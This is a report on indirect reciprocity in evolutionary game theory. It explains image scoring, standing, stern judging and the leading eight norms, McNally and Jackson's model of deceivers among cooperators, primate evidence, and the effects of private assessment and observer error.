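# Does reputation suppress deception in densely connected populations of agents?

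## How does reputation make it pay to help strangers?

In indirect reciprocity, someone who helps another person later receives help from somebody else. The later helper owes the first one nothing, and acts on what people know or say about the first helper's past conduct. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, the same two individuals exchange favours over repeated meetings. Evolutionary biologists and economists use indirect reciprocity to explain why people cooperate with strangers they will probably never meet again, in settings from village life to online trade. The biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term, thought that human moral systems grew out of indirect reciprocity, with the members of a group continually assessing one another.

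Such a system depends on reputation, which is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. (An agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program.) Because others act on what they see, reputation deters cheats whose conduct is visible, but it also gives cheats a reason to hide what they do. Cheats benefit from hiding only when helpers choose whom to help, since a cheat who would be helped regardless has nothing to hide. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, made this argument formally and noted that almost all earlier models treated cheats as passive while others assessed them. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), who founded the modern theory, expected deception and manipulation wherever reputation matters, but in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*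 they set these aside to work out the basic mechanism first.

Agents can deceive in three ways. They can hide their own defection, like a supplier who delivers short weight only when nobody is checking the scales. They can lie about others, by slandering an honest rival or vouching for a dishonest friend. And they can earn trust in order to exploit it later. For example, a seller might fill a hundred small orders honestly, then take payment for a large one and disappear. The reports about the hundred orders are all true, but they lead the buyer to expect that the seller will fill the large one too. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, observes that direct and indirect reciprocity both rest on an implicit assumption that agents behave consistently, so that their past is a guide to what they will do next.

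### The donation game

Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which two agents meet at random and chance makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If it refuses, neither agent's payoff changes. With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the values in McNally and Jackson's worked examples, an agent that gives help once and receives it once gains 1.0, while an agent that receives help once and never gives any gains 1.5. In a single encounter the donor always does better by refusing, but if everyone in the population refuses, no one gains anything.

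Payoffs in these models measure how well a strategy, or way of behaving, spreads. Agents with higher payoffs may leave more offspring who behave as they do, in the biological interpretation, or people may copy those who seem to be doing well, in the social one. The usual equation for both is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate x(π − π̄), where π is the strategy's payoff and π̄ is the population average. For example, if a strategy earns 1.0 and the average is 0.8, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 times its current value.

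A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare newcomer with a different strategy earns less than the residents do. Universal refusal is stable because everyone earns 0, while a lone helper loses 0.5 each time it gives and gets nothing back. If everyone helps unconditionally, the residents earn 1.0 but a lone cheat earns 1.5, so that strategy is not stable.

Discrimination can pass the test and still produce help. A conditional cooperator helps others unless it believes they are defectors. An open defector never helps and does not hide it. A deceiver also defects, but incurs a cost d to conceal its defection or to falsify reputations. The basic theory covers only conditional cooperators, open defectors and indiscriminate helpers.

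### How much donors need to know

Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Take a large population of conditional cooperators who give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt, and place a single open defector among them. When the defector needs help, the donor knows its record with probability q and refuses. With probability 1 − q the donor knows nothing and helps. Counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, the payoffs are:

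- open defector: b(1 − q)
- conditional cooperator: b − c

The cooperator does better when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > c/b.

With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the threshold is one third. If donors know a fifth of the records they need, the defector earns 1.2 against the cooperator's 1.0, and cheating spreads. If they know half, the defector earns 0.75 and cheating dies out. Nowak and Sigmund, who derived the condition, noted that it resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when their relatedness exceeds c/b. In Nowak and Sigmund's condition, the fraction of records that donors know replaces relatedness.

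A new defector has no record, so it collects help until its first refusals come to light. The simple version of the sum ignores this period. If each agent plays only a few games in its lifetime, the help a defector collects early on can be worth more than a good name. Nowak and Sigmund found that for reputation to work, the average number of games per lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, this means more than two games when donors know every record, more than five when they know half, and more than eleven when they know 40%. When q is just above c/b, reputation works only in populations whose members stay for a long time.

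The condition also doesn't explain how cooperation gets started. It shows only that conditional cooperators can persist once they are common. When they make up only a share x of the population and the rest are open defectors, there are fewer donors to reward a good record. If refusing a known defector doesn't harm the donor's own reputation, cooperators outperform defectors only when x exceeds c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)). With the same b and c as before, this threshold is half the population at q = 0.5 and one eighth at q = 0.8. Better information therefore both protects an established cooperative population and lowers the share of cooperators needed to establish one.

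### Image scoring and the cost of a rightful refusal

Once an agent's action is known, an assessment rule, also called a social norm, turns it into a good or bad reputation. Nowak and Sigmund began with the simplest rule, image scoring. Every agent starts with a score of 0, which rises by one each time the agent helps and falls by one each time it refuses, whoever the recipient is. An agent's strategy is to help only recipients whose score is at least some threshold k.

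In the first simulation, 100 agents with random thresholds each played about 2.5 games per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. After 166 generations, every surviving agent had a threshold of 0, the most discriminating of the cooperative strategies. When offspring could also occasionally switch to a random strategy, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. Where everyone cooperates, conditional and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. Once they are common enough, defectors exploit them and spread, until conditional cooperators drive the defectors out.

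Because of these cycles, defectors can take over only if they appear rarely. Nowak and Sigmund analysed a version with full information and two rounds, in which every agent acts as both donor and recipient in each round. With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, their formulas give three possible outcomes when a few open defectors enter a mixture of conditional and unconditional cooperators. If conditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the mixture, the defectors die out at once. If they make up between a half and two thirds, the defectors spread at first, but conditional cooperators gain on unconditional ones in the process, and the defectors then vanish, leaving a larger share of conditional cooperators than before. If they make up less than half, the defectors take over. Defectors who appear often therefore keep raising the share of conditional cooperators, while long gaps between their appearances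 give that share time to drift below one half by chance.

A deeper flaw in image scoring is that it penalises justified refusals. A donor who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as the cheat did. Suppose reputation depends only on an agent's last action as donor. Refusing saves the donor c now but loses it b later with probability q, the chance that the next donor knows about the refusal. When q exceeds c/b, the expected loss is greater than the saving. This holds whether the recipient is honest or a cheat, so a self-interested donor would help everybody.

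Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein argued in 2001 that a donor's future income depends on the donor's own score, so the recipient's score is irrelevant to the decision. But if everyone reasons that way, a good score no longer brings any benefit. Lecture slides from ICTS (2025), a research centre in Bangalore, present this objection as the reason image scoring cannot be a stable strategy. Nowak and Sigmund's own simulations support it. Cooperation fell below 0.1% of interactions when agents looked only at their own scores, but ranged from 55% to 80% when they also considered the recipient's.

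Honest mistakes make matters worse. Suppose a population consists only of conditional cooperators, everyone's record is known, and each intended act of help fails with probability ε. A donor whose help fails gets a bad reputation. The next donor refuses to help that agent and gets a bad reputation too, so bad reputations spread. In Sigmund's analysis, the share h of agents with a good reputation must satisfy h = (1 − ε)h, so h must be zero. If 5% of intended acts of help fail, fewer than half of the agents still have a good reputation after each has been a donor fourteen times.

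### Standing, stern judging and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden described a remedy in 1986, before the term "image scoring" existed. Under his concept of standing, an agent loses its good standing if it refuses to help a recipient in good standing, but keeps it if it refuses one in bad standing. Refusing a known cheat therefore saves the donor c with no later loss, so a self-interested donor would choose to cooperate conditionally. Retaliation doesn't spread, because other agents have no reason to punish a donor for refusing a cheat.

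Theorists have since studied several rules of this type. Simple standing is lenient and counts anything a donor does to a bad recipient as good. Stern judging is stricter and gives a bad reputation to donors who help bad recipients. For comparison, shunning gives a donor a bad reputation after any dealing with a bad recipient, whatever the donor does, while staying leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. The verdicts in the first five rows of the table below come from *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024). The last row gives the points on which the "leading eight" rules agree.

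| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |
| Leading eight | Good | Bad | Rules differ | Good if the donor was good; otherwise rules differ |

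All the rules treat good recipients the same way but differ on bad ones. The final column matters most, because it shows whether a donor can punish a bad recipient without losing its own good reputation. Morsky and colleagues' formulas show how large the effect can be. If all agents are conditional cooperators who share one opinion of everybody, and the only errors are attempts to help that fail at rate ε, simple standing keeps a share 1/(1 + ε) of the population in good repute. At an error rate of 5%, that share is about 95%, while under image scoring it eventually falls to zero.

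The leading eight come from an exhaustive search by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, published in 2004 and 2006. They let a verdict depend on three things: the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each can take two values, which makes eight possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. They combined each assessment rule with each of the 16 ways in which a donor might act on the two reputations, which gave 4,096 combinations. Only eight assessment rules could sustain a high level of cooperation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, sum up what the eight have in common:

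- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

These principles determine the verdict in five of the eight situations. The other three are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help one. In each of these, the donor can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 possible rules. They include simple standing, stern judging and staying, but not image scoring or shunning, which both judge a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

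The eight rules are stable only in the narrow sense that once a whole population judges by one of them, no small group can gain by acting differently, for example by always helping or never helping. Sigmund stresses that this leaves open whether a group that judges differently could spread. When he considered a population split between simple standing and stern judging, neither side had an advantage. From theory, we know much more about which rules would protect cooperation if everyone adopted them than about how a population would come to agree on one.

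It is also unclear how far people follow such rules. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as largely consistent with the four principles, but report mixed evidence on whether people excuse a justified refusal. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem content to judge only the action, possibly because keeping track of recipients' reputations as well is hard work. Image scoring may therefore describe much everyday judgement fairly well, even if it is a poor strategy.

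*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from pairs to groups. It studies a game in which each player may contribute to a common pot, which then grows and is split equally among all players. With three players, 128 norms kept cooperation high even when the pot grew by only a tenth. Under all of them, players contribute when both of the others have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation doesn't contribute when exactly one of the others has a bad one. With two players, the same principle yields the leading eight. Under 12 of the 128 norms, however, a population that starts with too few good reputations falls into general defection and stays there, whereas in the two-player game occasional lucky errors let good reputations recover.

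### What the basic theory takes for granted

The threshold q > c/b and the success of the leading eight depend on assumptions that deceivers have an incentive to undermine. One is that reports are true. The models allow for random errors, which affect honest agents and cheats alike, but not for liars who choose which agents to misreport.

Another assumption is that everyone shares one opinion of each agent, which theorists call public assessment. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, only one observer watches each encounter, and the whole population adopts that observer's judgment. Under private assessment, each agent forms its own opinion of the others, so a refusal to help that seems justified to the donor can look like cheating to an onlooker who thinks well of the recipient. Stern judging in particular works poorly when agents disagree in this way.

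The models also assume a well-mixed population, in which any two agents are equally likely to meet. Real agents deal mostly with their contacts and hear most of their news from them. Three measures describe the network of contacts. An agent's degree is its number of direct connections. Network density is the share of all possible connections that exist. Clustering is the tendency of an agent's contacts to be connected to each other.

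Suppose five traders are connected by links between Ann and Bo, Ann and Cy, Bo and Cy, Cy and Di, and Di and Ed. Cy has degree 3 and Ed has degree 1. The density is 0.5 because five of the ten possible links exist. Cy's clustering is one third because Ann and Bo are the only linked pair among the three possible pairs of Cy's contacts. Ann's clustering is 1 because Ann's two contacts are linked. If Ed cheats Di, Cy can hear of it directly from Di, but Ann and Bo hear of it only if Cy passes it on.

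Agents can have many contacts each (high degree) even when few of the possible connections in the population exist (low density). If each agent has ten contacts, a population of eleven is completely connected, but a population of a thousand has a density of 1%. Nowak and Sigmund ran a related test, though with onlookers drawn at random for each encounter instead of a fixed network. About ten agents watched each interaction whatever the population size, so in larger populations a smaller share of agents knew about any given act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the total in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100.

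Finally, the theory assumes that cheats do not hide their defections. The threshold calculation treats q as a property of donors that a defector cannot change, but a deceiver can change it. Let f be the chance that a deceiver hides a defection that donors would otherwise know about. Donors who know enough to shut out every open defector may still help a deceiver if f is high enough and the cost d of hiding is low enough.

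## Why can deceivers persist while they are rare?

McNally and Jackson modeled conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceivers to work out when agents benefit from hiding a defection. In the simplest version, deceivers either fail to spread or destroy the cooperation they depend on. In a second version, deception works best when few agents attempt it, and deceivers and cooperators can then coexist indefinitely.

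### What each strategy earns

The population is very large and well mixed. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, y the share of deceivers and z the share of open defectors, so that x + y + z = 1. In each round, each agent has one chance to give help and one chance to receive it.

A conditional cooperator refuses an open defector with probability q, the chance that it knows the defector's record. To refuse a deceiver, it must be in a position to know the record and the deceiver's attempt at hiding must also fail. Both happen together with probability q(1 − f). If q = 0.8 and f = 0.5, for example, cooperators refuse open defectors 80% of the time but deceivers only 40% of the time. The average payoffs per round are:

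- conditional cooperator: (b − c)x − c(1 − q(1 − f))y − c(1 − q)z
- deceiver: b(1 − q(1 − f))x − d
- open defector: b(1 − q)x

Cooperators gain b − c when they meet each other, and lose c whenever they help a cheat they fail to recognise. Deceivers get more help than open defectors, but lose d in every round, even when they meet another cheat, who would never have helped them anyway. The replicator equation then determines how each strategy's share of the population changes.

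McNally and Jackson write q for what this report calls f, and s for what it calls 1 − q. Their s is broader than a lack of information, since it includes cooperators' mistakes. They also leave open whether cooperators rely on reputation, on their own past dealings or on choosing their partners, so reputation is one of several cases the model covers. Two further assumptions matter below: donors know enough to keep out open defectors (q > c/b), and deceiving costs less than helping (d < c).

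### When hiding always works equally well

Suppose first that f is constant. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, a lone deceiver earns b(1 − q(1 − f)) − d and the cooperators earn b − c. The cooperators keep the deceiver out only if

bq(1 − f) > c − d.

The left-hand side is the help the deceiver loses because donors sometimes see through its deception. The right-hand side is what it saves in each round by using concealment instead of helping. If concealment did not reduce the deceiver's payoff, the condition would become q(1 − f) > c/b, which is the threshold for open defectors with q replaced by q(1 − f).

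With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0.15, a deceiver saves 0.35 per round. Donors who know half of all records can keep deceivers out as long as f is below 0.53. This limit rises to 0.71 if donors know 80% of records, and to 0.77 if they know all of them (q = 1). Above 0.77, donors can't keep deceivers out even with a record for everyone they meet, because the deceivers' records are too often false.

McNally and Jackson compare two cases at q = 0.8. When f = 0.5, a lone deceiver loses more from exposure than it saves, and deception disappears. When f = 0.8, deception spreads, and its advantage grows as it becomes more common. With d = 0.15, deceivers earn 0.11 more than cooperators when nearly everyone cooperates, 0.19 more when half the population does, and 0.27 more when cooperators have almost vanished. As deception spreads, cooperators waste more help on agents who give nothing back, and they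 don't become warier in this version.

The deceivers' success then undermines them. Concealment is worth its price only if there are enough cooperators to fool. Comparing the last two payoffs in the list above, a deceiver earns more than an open defector only if

bqfx > d.

In the example, this stops being true once cooperators fall below about 16% of the population. When no cooperators remain, each deceiver loses 0.15 per round on a disguise that gains it nothing, while an open defector earns 0. Open defectors therefore replace the deceivers, and the population stays in open defection. Even a short-lived invasion by skilled deceivers can end cooperation permanently.

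### When deception gets harder as it spreads

Many kinds of cheating do better the rarer they are (negative frequency dependence), so they can spread when rare without taking over. The usual explanation, given in the review *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, is that cheats live off cooperators, and as cheats multiply they meet more of their own kind and fewer cooperators. Laboratory work fits this pattern. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, researchers grew cultures in which unrelated cells mixed, and repeatedly transferred samples to fresh medium. After 41 transfers, all but one of these lines still contained both cheaters and cooperators.

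Running short of victims isn't enough to produce a stable mixture in McNally and Jackson's model, because cooperators suffer from the spread of deceivers as well. What the model needs is for deception itself to become less effective. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators learn to spot deception as they meet more of it, and they use the simplest formula that captures this:

f = 1 − y.

Deceivers almost always succeed when they are very rare and almost never when everyone is a deceiver. If the population contains no open defectors, f equals the cooperators' share x.

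The first deceiver now meets donors who suspect nothing. It earns b − d while the cooperators around it earn b − c, so it spreads whenever d < c. This condition doesn't depend on the tracking probability q. Better tracking can't keep the first deceiver out, because its record looks as good as anyone else's.

As deceivers become more common, donors catch more of them, and the two strategies can reach a balance. Setting the two payoffs equal, with no open defectors present, gives

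c − d = bqxy + cqy².

The left side is the deceiver's saving, as before. The first term on the right is the help that deceivers lose when cooperators recognise them, and the second is the cost that cooperators avoid by refusing recognised deceivers. Deceivers spread when y is below its balancing value, because the saving is then larger than the right side, and they decline when y is somewhat above it.

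McNally and Jackson studied this mixture numerically and charted the results. The values in the table below are new calculations from their payoffs, with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 throughout. The last column gives the payoff a lone open defector would get if it entered the mixture.

| Tracking (q) | Cost of deceiving (d) | Deceivers' share | Payoff of both residents | Payoff of a lone open defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
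| 0.7 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 29% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 15% | 0.79 | 0 |

Even when donors could know every record, deceivers make up more than a quarter of the population if deception costs 0.15. At that cost, raising q from 0.8 to 1 reduces the number of deceivers by about a quarter, while doubling the cost at q = 0.8 reduces it by about half. Doubling the cost also raises everyone's payoff, including that of the remaining deceivers, who have less competition and more cooperators to exploit. Each agent would earn 1.0 if there were no deceivers, so deception at a cost of 0.15 and q = 0.8 eliminates more than half of the gains from cooperation.

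If denser connections make a donor more likely to know a stranger's record, the table suggests that density reduces the number of deceivers without eliminating them. McNally and Jackson's model contains no network, so this inference goes beyond it. The inference also assumes that density changes q but not f or d, although a dense network might make hiding harder or false rumours easier to spread.

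The mixture can resist open defectors only if bqx² > d, and when tracking is poor it contains too few cooperators to meet this condition. With d = 0.15, open defectors invade once q falls below about 0.65, and the population ends in open defection. Without deceivers, cooperators can resist open defectors with a q of only one third, so the possibility of deception almost doubles the information that cooperation requires. With d = 0.3, the limit is about 0.49.

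Two conditions on how the mixture arises are easy to overlook. Universal open defection is stable in this version too, so a population must begin with enough cooperators to reach the mixture at all. And cooperators can invade a population made up only of deceivers if d > c(1 − q), that is, if a deceiver spends more on its disguise than a cooperator loses by mistakenly helping cheats. (McNally and Jackson print this inequality the other way round, but their payoffs give this direction.)

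### Does deception really lose its power?

The claim that a rare deceiver always invades depends on f being close to 1 when deceivers are rare. At d = 0.15, cooperators with perfect tracking would keep out even the first deceiver if donors saw through it more than 23% of the time. At q = 0.8, the threshold would be 29%. Agents who start out suspicious, perhaps because they remember an earlier wave of fraud, may therefore be able to keep deceivers out when naive agents can't.

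The other half of the assumption, that f falls as deception spreads, has some support from false alarm calls. Some birds and monkeys give a predator warning when there is no predator, then take the food that others leave behind. According to *Who do you trust?*, a study of wild Siberian jays, animals that often hear deceptive calls can learn to recognise them and stop responding to unreliable callers. The jays also use their social relationship with a caller to judge whether to believe it, so they don't have to learn by being fooled.

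Deceivers can counter this kind of learning by varying their signals. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied fork-tailed drongos, which use false alarm calls to steal food from other species. The victims responded less when they heard the same false alarm repeatedly, as the assumption predicts. But they kept responding when the call varied, and drongos changed their call when they repeatedly targeted the same species. In the model, a deceiver with several disguises can keep f high even after deception has become common. The situation is then closer to the constant-f version, in which the population risks collapse.

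Victims may also have good reason to keep believing signals that may be false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, explains that frequent false signals can be stable when ignoring a true signal is very harmful and responding to a false one does little harm. A monkey loses much more by ignoring a warning of a real predator than by abandoning a piece of fruit. Similarly, donors who risk their own reputation whenever they refuse someone honest may prefer to tolerate a fair number of cheats.

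### Deception and cooperation in primates

McNally and Jackson also reasoned that if conditional cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, species that cooperate in more ways should show more deception. They tested this prediction on 24 primate species: 3 prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), 7 New World monkeys, 10 Old World monkeys and 4 apes.

McNally and Jackson measured deception by counting recorded cases in which an animal used a normal behaviour in a context where another animal was likely to misread it, to the first animal's advantage. Most cases came from a catalogue that Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten compiled in 1990 by surveying primate researchers, and the rest were later examples from the literature. McNally and Jackson scored each species' cooperation from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young.

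Several other factors could produce a spurious link. Researchers see more deception in species they watch more, so the analysis controlled for the number of scientific papers on each species. It also controlled for the relative size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain), which earlier work had linked to deception, and for the tendency of closely related species to resemble each other.

Species with higher cooperation scores had more recorded deception. Among free-living animals, each extra point, meaning one more form of cooperation, was associated with an increase of 0.96 in the logarithm of the deception count plus one (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). If the logarithm is natural, the count plus one was about 2.6 times as high for each point. When McNally and Jackson included captive animals, the coefficient was 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005). Relative neocortex size had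 no significant effect in either analysis, and using absolute neocortex volume instead barely changed the results.

McNally and Jackson warn that the deception records are almost entirely anecdotes and are open to conscious and unconscious bias. They call their analysis initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test. The cooperation score is also crude, since it treats a species that shares food every day the same as one that shares it occasionally. A correlation across 24 species can't show that cooperation led to deception, because animals with complicated social lives may have more occasions for both.

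The data also bear only on the general idea that cooperation attracts deceivers. They don't show whether deceivers do better when they are rare, the assumption on which the mixture's stability depends. More systematic observation helps only partly, because observers can't easily tell whether a signal is deceptive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently false alarms became more frequent when competition for food was high, but notes that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress. The study found insufficient evidence that the monkeys had any counter-strategy.

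### Cycles and takeovers in related models

Other models of lying often produce no lasting mixture of honest and deceptive agents, and the contrast helps to show what McNally and Jackson's result needs. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) simulates agents on a grid who copy whatever each neighbour reports as its last move, even if the report is a lie. The agents' tendency to tell the truth evolves. As in the constant-f version, one side took over. Populations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ended up entirely as truthful cooperators if agents initially told the truth 75% of the time, and entirely as lying defectors if they did so 65% of the time. These agents never learn to discount a report, so lying doesn't become less effective as it spreads.

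The outcome is different when learning lags behind lying. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) analysed a game in which senders report the result of a coin toss and gain if receivers guess it wrongly. Lying spreads when more than half of the receivers believe what they hear, and belief declines when more than half of the senders lie. In an infinitely large population, the two shares cycle indefinitely around one half. In a finite one, chance soon pushes the cycle to an extreme, and a single strategy takes over in each role. The average time this takes grows only in proportion to population size, whereas the time to leave a stable mixture typically grows exponentially. In McNally and Jackson's formula, cooperators' vigilance adjusts immediately to the current number of deceivers, which prevents such cycles. Real learning takes time, so swings between trust and suspicion are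 at least as plausible as a steady 40%.

Deceivers can also survive without any fall in f if agents interact only with their neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, placed the same three strategies on a square grid and let deceivers always fool cooperators. Their payoffs correspond to a donation game with b = 1.3 and c = 0.3. When open defectors were always detected and deception reduced a deceiver's payoff only slightly, all three strategies persisted. Cooperators spread into areas of open defection, deceivers into areas of cooperation, and open defectors into areas of deceivers because they avoided this reduction in payoff.

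This chase meant that, over part of the range, raising the cost of deception increased the number of deceivers, because it hurt the open defectors who preyed on them even more. It also meant that, at a deception cost of 0.2, better detection of open defectors eventually stopped helping cooperators, because deceivers replaced the open defectors. Szolnoki and Perc found similar results on random networks in which every agent had the same number of links. So in a structured population, a policy aimed only at visible cheats may replace open cheating with deception more than it reduces cheating overall.

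### Why Heller and Mohlin rule out the mixture

A result by the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin seems to contradict McNally and Jackson. The final version of their paper, *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), proves that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone behaves efficiently, meaning that each pair of agents maximises its combined payoff. In the donation game, this means that everyone helps. An earlier version (2015) reached the same conclusion under the assumption that cleverer agents always deceive less clever ones completely.

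Each agent in the model has a set of preferences, which can differ from its real payoffs, and a level of cleverness. Greater cleverness carries a larger deduction from the agent's payoff. When two agents of different levels meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it can make its opponent believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if the two are equally clever, each sees the other's preferences and responds to them as well as it can. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers can earn more than the residents, whatever the newcomers' preferences and level of cleverness.

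The result describes what a stable population must look like if one exists, so it doesn't imply that evolution will remove deceivers. The donation game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma when both agents choose whether to help. For the prisoner's dilemma, Heller and Mohlin showed that cooperation is stable only if the gain from cheating a cooperator is no greater than the cost of deception divided by its chance of success. In the notation used here, and with only one level of deceiver, the condition is c ≤ d/f. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.15, it fails when f exceeds 0.3, and no stable population of any kind then exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of different cleverness exploit one another.

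Heller and Mohlin's deceivers are harder to keep out than McNally and Jackson's because they know when a deception has failed. An exposed deceiver can still cooperate and collect b − c, so it loses only d. In McNally and Jackson's model, an exposed deceiver has already defected, and it loses the help it would have received. At q = 1 and f = 0.5, with the same b, c and d as before, a lone deceiver earns 1.1 under Heller and Mohlin's assumptions and 0.6 under McNally and Jackson's. Cooperators earn 1.0 in both.

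Heller and Mohlin's argument against a lasting mixture assumes that equally clever agents can see each other's preferences. If a group of deceivers refused to help each other, equally clever newcomers could treat everyone else exactly as those deceivers do, but recognise and help their own kind. The newcomers would earn more and spread, so in a stable population every type must already cooperate with itself. But if agents do well with their own type and badly with others, any type that becomes slightly more common will meet its own kind more often, earn more and grow further. This is the opposite of negative frequency dependence, and it makes any mixture unstable.

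McNally and Jackson's deceivers have no such ability. When two of them meet, both refuse and both lose d, so deceivers do worst among other deceivers, which helps keep them rare. McNally and Jackson's model also allows only three fixed strategies, so a deceiver that helps fellow deceivers can never appear. In their model f also falls as deceivers spread, whereas in Heller and Mohlin's model the chance of success depends only on how clever the two agents are.

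McNally and Jackson's assumptions better fit isolated fraudsters who can't tell each other from honest traders, while Heller and Mohlin's better fit a ring of sellers who know one another and deal honestly among themselves. But Heller and Mohlin's finding that cooperation is stable requires agents to recognise each other's type perfectly whenever deception fails. When Heller and Mohlin (2019) let agents recognise each other's type only some of the time, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was no longer stable, however much deception cost. When equals could never recognise each other's type in the 2015 version, universal defection became stable.

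## What happens when observers disagree or lie?

The leading eight sustain cooperation if the whole population shares one opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this arrangement to a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Under private assessment, agents see different events, misjudge some of them and hear different rumours, so two honest agents can hold opposite views of a third. Such disagreement can end cooperation even if nobody lies. Gossip can restore agreement, but it also gives speakers a chance to lie.

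### How one mistake spreads

Suppose three agents, Ann, Bo and Cy, think well of one another and use the stern judging rule. Bo helps Ann. Ann and Bo judge this correctly, but Cy mistakenly concludes that Bo is bad. When Cy next has the chance to help Bo, Cy refuses and considers the refusal justified. Ann and Bo still think Bo is good, so they now think Cy is bad for refusing. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use this sequence in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* to show how a single error multiplies.

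If Ann now refuses to help Cy, Ann and Bo approve, but Cy thinks Ann has cheated. Ann and Bo keep helping each other, while Cy neither helps them nor gets their help. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that private judgements can split larger populations into subgroups with little or no cooperation between them. Such breakdowns are less likely when agents rate each other on a finer scale than "good" and "bad".

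Observers are especially likely to misread justified refusals when most agents have good reputations. Suppose 90% of all opinions are good and agents form them independently. When a donor refuses a recipient it considers bad, any given observer has a 90% chance of considering that recipient good and therefore seeing the refusal as cheating.

### Which assessment rules survive disagreement

In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight norms with agents who judged privately and sometimes made mistakes. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) reports that none of the eight could maintain cooperation when competing with unconditional helpers and open defectors.

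Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's own analysis is less bleak. They considered all 16 rules that depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, which together give four situations, each judged good or bad. Everyone watches every encounter, but each observer independently reaches the wrong verdict with probability μ. A rule is stable if none of the other 15 can invade it. Only three can be stable: simple standing, shunning, and one that makes everyone's reputation bad, under which almost nobody helps.

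Simple standing survives because it approves of anyone who helps, whatever the recipient's reputation. Observers who disagree about the recipient therefore still agree about a donor who helps. Under stern judging, the donor's reputation always depends on the recipient's, so every disagreement about a recipient becomes a disagreement about the donor too. Errors accumulate until each agent, even an open defector, looks good to half of the others. Stern judges can then no longer tell defectors from cooperators, so stern judging is unstable at any error rate and any ratio of b to c.

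If observers misjudge a small share μ of what they see, donors under simple standing help in about 1 − 2μ of encounters, or 96% when μ is 2%. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range, where donors help in only about μ of encounters.

Simple standing also has limits. With 10% errors, it is stable at b/c = 3, the ratio in the running example of b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. At b/c = 1.1 image scorers can invade, and at b/c = 20 agents who think well of everybody can invade, which leaves fewer agents who refuse to help defectors.

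Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict with Hilbe's simulations to a difference in method. They asked whether a small group of newcomers can spread in a very large population. Hilbe and colleagues asked which strategies take over in a finite population, where chance also matters. Simple standing may therefore resist small invasions under private assessment and still lose to other strategies in the long run.

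### Why opinions must be correlated

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) traces many of these conflicting results to one quantity. Let h be the share of opinions that are good, and let a be the chance that one agent thinks well of a third party given that another agent does. Then a equals h if agents form their opinions independently, and 1 if they all share the same opinions.

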